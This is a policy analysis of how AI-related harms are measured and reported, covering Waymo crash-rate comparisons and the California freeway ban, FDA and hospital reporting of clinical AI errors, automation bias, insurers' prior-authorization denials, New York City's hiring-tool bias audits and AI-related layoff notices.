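Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. By the company's own analysis, they were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, while human drivers would have been in 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. There were also 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three instead of 58.

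Waymo counts the crashes it reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. It publishes the report numbers and mileage files so that others can repeat the calculation. The figure for human drivers requires more judgment. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then adds unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

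This last step matters quite a lot, because if police learn of only 68% of injury crashes, the true human rate is 47% higher than the recorded rate. Without the adjustment, the human figure would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage about 74%. Some adjustment is fair, because Waymo must report even alleged injuries, but the right size for each city is unknown. It is reassuring that Waymo still finds 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed than human drivers have, since it makes no such adjustment for those crashes.

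Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the automated cars' total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They reduced 1,692 federal records, many of them duplicates, to 977 incidents, then excluded those that were not crashes, did not occur on public roads or involved manual driving. They used the narratives of the remaining 736 to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and found that only 22% might have met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

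For crashes with injuries, the two analyses arrive at almost the same percentage from very different rates:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
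| Human rate in San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Difference in San Francisco | 90% fewer | 76% fewer |

The human crash rate for San Francisco is five times as high in Waymo's analysis as in Teoh and colleagues'. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains some of the gap, and geography probably explains most of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense streets where most of its customers are. Waymo's approach is better in principle because its cars drive on those streets, but it makes the result depend heavily on a statistical model. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, including those without injuries, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

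The overall finding is fairly solid. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Waymo's researchers had already found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, so the advantage has held as the service has grown much larger. Insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, also show large reductions. But no outside study is fully independent of the company, because Teoh and colleagues also had to use Waymo's mileage figures and the reports it wrote.

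### Objections to the comparison

Many robotaxis drive around empty, which can lower their injury rates because there is no one inside to hurt. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people aboard. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seats. The similar reduction in airbag crashes is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result. But empty miles add traffic, and passengers might prefer a rate for occupied cars. Waymo does not publish the mileage needed to calculate one.

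Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or asleep. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with sober taxi drivers. Waymo says it cannot make one, because nobody records how many miles sober drivers or taxi drivers cover. It points instead to an insurance study over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human-driven cars of recent model years. The second figure accounts for older cars but not for drunk drivers. The average is the right benchmark for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but beating it does not show that a particular robotaxi is as safe as it should be. Teoh and colleagues also warn against equating a lower crash rate with "safe".

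It is too early to draw conclusions about deaths. Human drivers in the same cities were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so average drivers would have had about one in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo had none, which is little evidence either way. The company says it still has too few miles to report fatal crashes as a separate category.

The greatest weakness for someone watching for new dangers is that Waymo combines all its miles since driverless service began. If a software update doubled the rate of injury crashes over the latest 10 million miles, the cumulative rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69. Waymo replies that recent miles already dominate the total and that smaller samples give less certain results. Both points are true, but Waymo could easily publish a quarterly rate beside the cumulative one and let readers decide how much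 weight to give it.

### Did the reports give warning of the freeway ban?

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 in the Bay Area, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred the company from California's freeways. The ban covers both driverless testing and the taxi service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

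Readers of the published figures would have had no warning of the problem. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so there was no crash to report to NHTSA. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because the company had driven too few freeway miles for a useful result. Even if the comparison had included freeways, it would have counted a car that drove through a construction site and narrowly missed the workers as driving safely. The old disengagement reports would not have helped either, because they did not cover the deployed service.

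Yet Waymo and the DMV already knew about the problem. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. The DMV said the Highway 101 incident happened despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed similar incidents. Passengers who looked up Waymo's safety record in October would have found an excellent crash rate but no count of these incidents.

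In the same month that Waymo paused its freeway rides, NHTSA turned down the proposal to collect reports of near misses. It was right that requiring a report of every near miss would produce too many trivial ones, but it could ask for reports of a few serious kinds, such as entering a closed road or driving around a police blockade. California's new measures might not capture such events. A car that drives smoothly into a construction zone has not braked hard or become immobilized, and its software may not register a failure. A police notice would record the event only if an officer saw it.

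Waymo's good crash record is consistent with the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard". The record comes from hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, while the ban concerns an uncommon situation on faster roads, where a single mistake could kill several workers. Human drivers also stray into construction zones, but comparing Waymo with them would be difficult because there is probably no good count of how often they do so without hitting anything.

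The DMV can judge Waymo's progress without that comparison. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It could start by publishing how often its cars entered closed roads per million freeway miles, before and after each attempt to fix the problem.

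## Hospitals' reports on clinical AI

When AI contributes to an injury in a US hospital, the hospital usually has to tell only the manufacturer, which must then tell a federal regulator. For some of the most common AI tools, neither the hospital nor the manufacturer has to report anything. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, report crashes directly to a federal regulator.

### One missed bleed and where the report goes

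Suppose a hospital uses software, cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that moves head scans with signs of bleeding to the top of the radiologist's queue. One night it fails to flag a bleed. The scan waits three hours, and the patient survives with permanent brain damage.

The first report of an AI error goes into the hospital's own incident system, but only if someone realizes that AI played a part and writes it up. That can be hard to recognize, because a scan that the software overlooked looks like any other scan in a long queue. ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient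 or affected a care decision. The sample is too small to support a national estimate, but it is worrying that about a third of the people who should know could not tell. AHA's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) lists ECRI's advice to hospitals, which includes documenting when staff use AI and how it affects the diagnosis.

The hospital may also send the report to a patient safety organization (PSO), a federally listed body that collects confidential reports from many hospitals. Aviation's confidential system collects reports from pilots in much the same way. ECRI runs a PSO that has gathered more than eight million reports of safety events of all kinds. In August 2026, ECRI expanded its separate Problem Reporting Network to take reports of AI errors, including those staff caught in time. The network's experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and alert manufacturers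 and regulators to wider hazards.

The remaining channels are sometimes compulsory. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a hospital that suspects a device contributed to a serious injury must tell the manufacturer within 10 work days. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA, or five work days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The FDA might hear of the missed bleed about six weeks after the hospital recognized the problem. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had to tell the FDA directly.

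| Recipient | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's incident system | Depends on hospital policy | Depends on hospital policy | Depends on hospital policy |
| Patient safety organization | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Manufacturer | Required within 10 work days | Required within 10 work days | Voluntary |
| FDA | Required within 10 work days | Required only if the manufacturer is unknown | Voluntary |

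Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of their death and injury reports, which could help the agency notice when a manufacturer has failed to pass on a report.

The FDA might never have learned of the miss if a radiologist had happened to open the scan early. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but only once they know about it. They would most likely learn of it from the hospital, which has no duty to report it.

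### Note-takers and homemade models

US law excludes most administrative software from its definition of a medical device. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis of the advice themselves.

Suppose an AI note-taker, which listens to a consultation and drafts the record, writes that a patient takes 50 mg of a drug when the patient said 15. A hurried doctor signs the note, and the overdose causes a serious injury. The hospital can file an internal report, inform a patient safety organization (PSO) and complain to the vendor. But if the note-taker is not legally a device, the FDA's rules do not require the hospital or the vendor to report the injury. In ECRI's survey, note-takers were the AI tools respondents encountered most often (37%), ahead of decision support built into patient records and clinical chatbots (31% each).

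Britain draws a similar line. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has confirmed that some products intended only to transcribe or summarize consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not devices under current rules. England's health safety investigator can still examine these products, and Taylor's (2026) *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* reports that it has begun investigating AI note-taking in hospitals.

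Another gap involves prediction models that hospitals build for themselves. They commonly run without FDA clearance, and there is no outside manufacturer to notify. If such a model stops working, only the people who built it or use it can find out.

### What 943 reports reveal

The FDA has long published device reports in a database called MAUDE, which it planned to replace with a new system in May 2026. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two types of product, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter with an app, account for 594 of the reports (63%). The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports. This is inconsistent with its table, in which the four most-reported product types account for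 only 82%.

The FDA has two reports under the product code for software that flags urgent scans. The Dublin hospital's tool, which is software of this kind, failed to flag 14 clots in four months. Even in the United States, most such misses would not have to be reported to the FDA, so the two reports are almost no evidence of how often these tools fail.

All 943 reports lack the location of the event, which matters a lot for AI because a tool may work well in one hospital and badly in another. The date is missing from 32% of them and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% of reports on medical devices in general.

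Even a complete report may not show what the AI did. Both reports filed as deaths concern users of the glucose meter, and in each case the relative who called did not believe the meter was to blame. Another report records an injury after HeartFlow, a heart analysis product, gave a false negative, but the company traced the mistake to one of its analysts. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on AI devices for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, and could not tell for another 148 (35%).

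The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but both were for failing to send an emergency alert to the right people. The makers of the devices with the most reports may just be more diligent about reporting. Doctors who find a tool useless may stop looking at it without telling anyone, because it hasn't malfunctioned.

A hospital also can't tell from a report about one patient that a tool's predictions are off. If a tool gives someone an 80% chance of having a disease and the person turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still be sound, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the tool gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high, but the hospital would have to compare all 100 predictions with the patients' diagnoses to notice.

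*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared problem reports with recalls for 903 AI devices. Of these, 52 had reports in MAUDE, and 826 had neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice in any of 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices, and about half of those (22) were among the 826 with no report or notice.

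Reports of problems with how people used a device were especially strongly associated with recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports, compared with 31 of the other 872. The numbers are small, so the statistical uncertainty is large, but the pattern is plausible. Hospitals know much more than manufacturers about how their staff use a tool.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that adverse events had been reported for 5.2% of AI devices, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their errors may be harder to recognize. Some manufacturers also file late, incomplete or inaccurate reports. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study of devices of all kinds in which such reports led to an undercount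 of at least 12,000 adverse events.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to a model's training data, the conditions of its use and its performance. That would help with changes that manufacturers make themselves. But, as Babic and colleagues partly acknowledge, a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has started treating older patients or bought a new scanner unless the hospital tells it.

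### How many hospitals test their own tools

Hospitals have good reason to test AI tools on their own patients, because the tools often come with limited evidence. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

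Many hospitals test the predictive models they use, but far from all do. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

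Such percentages depend on how researchers define testing. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had been evaluated for accuracy, evaluated for bias and monitored after launch. A hospital got credit for each activity if it covered most or all of its predictive AI. A hospital that carefully tested its one dangerous model but didn't test its three harmless ones would get no credit. The questions also didn't cover what the tests found, so a hospital that discovered a useless model and kept it would count the same as one that fixed it.

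*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes a local test of a Stanford model for identifying hospital patients who might need to discuss their wishes for future care. The researchers compared the model with clinicians' judgments of 225 patients. The model flagged 85 patients, and the clinicians agreed with about 80% of the flags. Among Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was recorded as "Other", they agreed with only 29% of the flags. Many other groups had fewer than ten patients to compare, too few for a conclusion. Small hospitals will often have this problem, so they may be unable to test for bias unless they pool their results with other hospitals.

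### Guidance without figures, and what 2026 added

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance covers more tools than the FDA's rules do, including those for writing notes, scheduling and billing. It recommends that hospitals validate tools regularly, compare outputs with known results, check for bias before and after launch, and tell leaders and vendors about errors. It also recommends more frequent checks of tools that influence clinical decisions than of administrative tools.

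The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommend voluntary, "blinded" reporting of safety events, in which an independent body shares the lessons without naming the hospital. They suggest using existing channels, such as patient safety organizations, and reporting to the FDA when the tool is a regulated device. They argue that voluntary reporting avoids a regulatory burden that could stifle innovation.

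A better argument for confidentiality is that frightened staff don't report mistakes. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) lists a "culture of blame" and poor recognition and reporting of harm among the year's ten leading safety concerns. But voluntary reports alone cannot give a rate of harm. The guidance recommends a dashboard for AI tools but does not ask hospitals to publish anything from it. Usage volumes would embarrass nobody, so there seems to be little reason to keep them confidential too.

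The US may get better data on how AI devices perform. In November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). In August the FDA (2026) had asked for comments on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after launch. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Neither the contract nor the request for comments has yet added to what hospitals must report.

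Proposals in Britain go further. In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices for as long as they are in use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) adds that the public should be able to look up adverse incidents for a specific device. The commission also wants more regular performance reports, contracts that divide responsibilities between manufacturers and hospitals, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and devices. The government has not yet responded.

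A public search tool would be welcome, but the MHRA would need to show usage figures alongside the incidents. It could get those figures only from hospitals or from manufacturers that can see how often customers run their software.

### What 900 overrides can mean

Most of the evidence on overrides comes from older hospital software that warns doctors prescribing drugs about allergies, dangerous combinations and excessive doses. These warnings mostly follow fixed rules rather than learned models, but as with AI, doctors must choose whether to follow or override them, and hospitals have logged their responses for many years.

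*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In each study, reviewers later read patients' charts and judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and from zero to 95% for alerts about drug combinations. Reviewers within a study largely agreed with each other, so the differences probably come from the alerts, the hospitals and the criteria.

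A high override rate can mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings or that they are being shown bad ones. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 warnings about drugs and kidney function. Reviewers checked 289 of the overrides and judged 85 (29.4%) appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, by contrast, reviewers considered only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so alerts in general were probably more relevant than that.

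Suppose a hospital reports that its software produced 1,000 alerts and staff overrode 900. The table gives three invented cases that all fit this report. An alert is "factually correct" if its information about the patient is true, and it "needs action" if a careful reviewer would have changed the treatment.

| | Poor tool | Tired staff | Good judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
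| Overrides | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Factually correct alerts | 70 | 600 | 600 |
| Alerts that need action | 70 | 500 | 90 |
| Alerts that need action but staff override | 5 | 440 | 5 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 99% | 51% | 99% |

With the poor tool, nearly all the alerts are false and staff rightly ignore them. The tired staff have a fairly good tool but dismiss 440 warnings they should have acted on. In the last case, most alerts are true, but staff have information that the software lacks. For example, two drugs may interact, but the patient has taken both for years and has regular blood tests.

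A chart review of 100 randomly chosen overrides would be plenty to identify the tired staff, because only 51% of their overrides are right, compared with 99% in the other two cases. To distinguish the poor tool from good judgment, the reviewers would also have to record whether each alert was factually correct. The hospital should repair or remove the poor tool, give the tired staff fewer and better alerts, and modify the third tool to take account of blood tests.

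Hospitals can get clues more easily from their logs. If doctors dismiss more alerts late in a shift, or within a second of seeing them, fatigue is a likely cause. In the kidney study, the 40 prescribers who received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. This suggests fatigue but doesn't prove it, because a prescriber who sees the same warning about the same patient every month has good reason to dismiss it.

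Override rates also leave out alerts the software failed to give, just as the Met's table leaves out wanted people the cameras missed.

### When almost nobody overrides

A very low override rate can also be a warning of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, very experienced readers rated about 82% of the mammograms correctly and inexperienced readers about 80%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 45% and 20%. ECRI made AI in diagnosis its top safety concern for 2026 and warned that too much trust in a model can cause the misdiagnoses the model was meant to prevent (Healthcare Innovation, *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient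 Safety Challenge List*).

A hospital can detect whether staff are accepting an AI tool's errors by comparing the override rate with the tool's error rate. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 50 wrong, and staff override five of its readings. Even if all five overrides were right, staff accepted 45 errors. In general, if the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and staff override it in a share *r*, they accept errors in at least *e* − *r* of all cases. Here that is 5% − 0.5%, or 4.5%. The true figure is higher if some of the overrides were mistakes.

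If the tool had made only five errors, the same override rate of 0.5% could mean that staff caught every one. The hospital therefore needs to estimate the tool's error rate without relying on those staff, for example by having other radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays without seeing the AI's answer. This is expensive, and the London hospital trust could afford to have only 200 scans re-read. But without such a check, a hospital that cites human review as a safeguard has little evidence that the review works. Schabacker similarly argued that a rule requiring a clinician to look at an X-ray gives limited protection if the clinician only glances at it.

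### Insurers' denials

Health insurers also use software to help decide whether to pay for treatment, and they publish more about the results than hospitals do. In prior authorization, doctors ask an insurer for approval before treating a patient. KFF, a health policy research group, analyzed these requests in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people. Insurers decided nearly 50 million requests in 2023 and fully or partly denied 3.2 million, or 6.4%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the appealed denials.

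Overturned denials were therefore about 9.6% of all denials. As with platforms' moderation, neither 82% nor 9.6% is the error rate. Some denials are overturned because of documents that the doctor sent only with the appeal, so those denials may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

A federal rule has made such figures easier to find since 2026. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal insurance marketplace must publish on their own websites what share of requests they approved, denied and approved after appeal, and how long their decisions took. But the rule does not require them to separate decisions that involved AI from those that did not, and KFF's figures don't separate them either. If an insurer's denial rate rose from 6% to 10%, readers could not tell whether new software, a stricter policy or a different mix of requests caused the increase.

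Insurers could publish the same figures separately for requests that software recommended denying, along with how often human reviewers disagreed with the software. Suppose reviewers rejected only one of 1,000 recommended denials, and the insurer later reversed 96 of the other 999 on appeal. Unless new documents explained most of the reversals, that would be strong evidence that the reviewers were approving denials without properly checking them.

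## Employers' reports on hiring tools and AI-related job losses

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish a bias audit of their hiring software only if they rely on it heavily enough, and each employer judges that for itself. Medicare Advantage insurers, by contrast, must publish their denial rates whether or not they use AI. The New York law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it.

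### Which hiring tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

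Whether the law covers a tool therefore depends partly on how the employer uses it. Suppose two firms buy the same program for scoring résumés from 0 to 100. One firm interviews the 20 highest scorers, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one because it says its recruiters give the score no more weight than experience or references. A low score could keep the same applicant from getting an interview at either firm, but only the first would have to disclose the tool. US agencies have similar latitude in deciding whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision. An earlier draft of the city's law would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to SHRM, a trade association for human resources managers.

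A covered employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants in the city that a tool will assess them and on what criteria. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city has no central collection of the audits, so anyone comparing them must search company websites one by one.

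### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 200 of the men (50%) and 105 of the women (35%). The impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Auditors also calculate the ratio for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool produces scores instead of a yes or no, they compare the share of each group that scored above the median.

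A rule of thumb in US discrimination law is that a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that a selection process may be discriminating. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool under the city's law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, partly because employers may pool their data with those of the vendor's other customers. For example, ten employers might each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them the tool passes half of each group, but at the tenth it passes 50 men and 30 women, a ratio of 0.6. In the pooled data the tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.96. The same can happen inside one company if the tool treats applicants unequally for only one kind of job. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias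 audits while still discriminating by race and role, as reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose applicants at random would score very well. And readers can't tell whether a ratio of 0.75 is better or worse than the firm's recruiters would produce without the tool, because nobody has to audit the recruiters.

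### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers in the fall of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the findings and invited employers to correct mistakes. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Most of the sample came from lists of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to restaurants or warehouses.

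The study could not show that any particular employer broke the law, so it does not establish that about 95% of them did. A firm without a public audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an unflattering audit that it prefers not to publish. It may have notified applicants by email, or put the documents where the students didn't find them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

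The denominator is again missing, in this case the number of employers that used covered tools. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The share of employers using covered tools that had posted one could therefore range from 5%, if all 267 used such tools, to 100%, if only those 14 did. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed their survey said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

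Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The published ratios are therefore probably a poor guide to hiring software in general, though this evidence doesn't prove that employers hid bad results.

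More audits appeared later, though not many. By early November 2024, 16 months after the law took effect, Gerchick et al. (2025) had collected 44 reports, which were all the public audits they knew of.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective". The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period under review, according to Hoodline (2026). It would probably receive few complaints even if violations were common, because an applicant who gets no notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved. Applicants who did suspect it would have had trouble reporting it. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311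 hotline, 75% never reached the department.

The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems for the same companies. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Reviewing published audits cannot identify employers that should have published one but didn't. The department's most useful promise may therefore be to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools "where appropriate". An inspector who watches a recruiter work through 50 applications can get a sense of how much the tool's score affects the recruiter's decisions.

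The department has become a stronger enforcer in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. On AI, Levine emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

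New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) lists a bill, still in committee, to create an AI oversight office in the department with an online complaint portal. Better routes for complaints should help, but the employer would still decide about coverage under both measures.

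### What employers say against the law

Employers have some good objections. Many recruiters could not honestly say whether they give a score more weight than "any other criterion." Someone who sees a score of 35 before opening a résumé may read the résumé less generously without noticing. DLA Piper calls the analysis "highly fact-specific" and suggests working through it with lawyers, which a bank can afford more easily than a small dental chain. Companies that hire in several states must also follow different rules in each. Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers who write about the compliance burden, point to Illinois, which has had its own notice requirement for AI in employment decisions since January 2026.

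The legal risk of publishing is more serious. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence to use against it, and no federal safe harbor protects it. *Null Compliance* puts the city's theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination case could cost much more. A cautious lawyer might well advise a client with a bad audit to keep it private and risk the fine. The law therefore most discourages employers from publishing the audits that applicants most need to see. The city can't grant immunity from federal law, but legislators who copy its approach could give some protection to employers that publish a bad ratio and promptly fix the tool.

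Employers also can't calculate a ratio by race for applicants whose race they don't know, and ratios for small groups are erratic. If ten people from one group apply and four advance, against 50% of the most-selected group, the ratio is 0.8. One more success would raise it to 1.0, and one fewer would lower it to 0.6. The city therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the reports in *Null Compliance* omitted 20% of their ratios on this ground, mostly for Indigenous groups. A minimum number of applicants would be a better rule than a minimum share, because 2% of 50,000 applicants is 1,000 people, which is more than enough for a stable ratio.

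*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and that all the audits go in one public collection. It would also help a lot if the city took the smaller step of requiring every large employer to state which hiring software it uses and, if it has no audit, why the law doesn't apply. US agencies already list the AI uses they presumed to be high-impact and then exempted, so outsiders can at least dispute the exemptions.

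### A checkbox that nobody ticked

New York State has tried asking employers about jobs lost to AI. Companies with 50 or more employees must notify the state before a mass layoff, which SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* describes as at least 25 workers or a third of the workforce at one site. Since March 2025, the notice form has had a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that check it must name the technology.

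National Law Review reports that in roughly the first year, more than 160 New York companies filed layoff notices and none ticked the box for AI or automation. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason, and a SkillSyncer count in which AI or automation was explicitly cited as a contributing cause in 56% of 267 layoffs. At SkillSyncer's rate, about 90 of the New York companies would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough because the two lists cover different layoffs, but a count of zero is still hard to believe.

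Companies have different reasons to mention AI to different audiences. In a letter to shareholders, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason for cutting the company from about 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. Shareholders may like to hear that a company is becoming more efficient, but a notice to the labor department brings no such approval. Onwards HR (2025) quotes its chief executive, Sarah Rodehorst, on the "real reputational risk" of blaming a layoff on AI. The form doesn't say how much AI must have contributed to a layoff to count, so companies can leave the box empty without feeling that they have lied.

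A bill described by BillTrack50 would have employers estimate the percentage of positions affected and briefly describe the technology, instead of answering yes or no. The bill has been in a state senate committee since January 2026.

### Bills that would require regular reports

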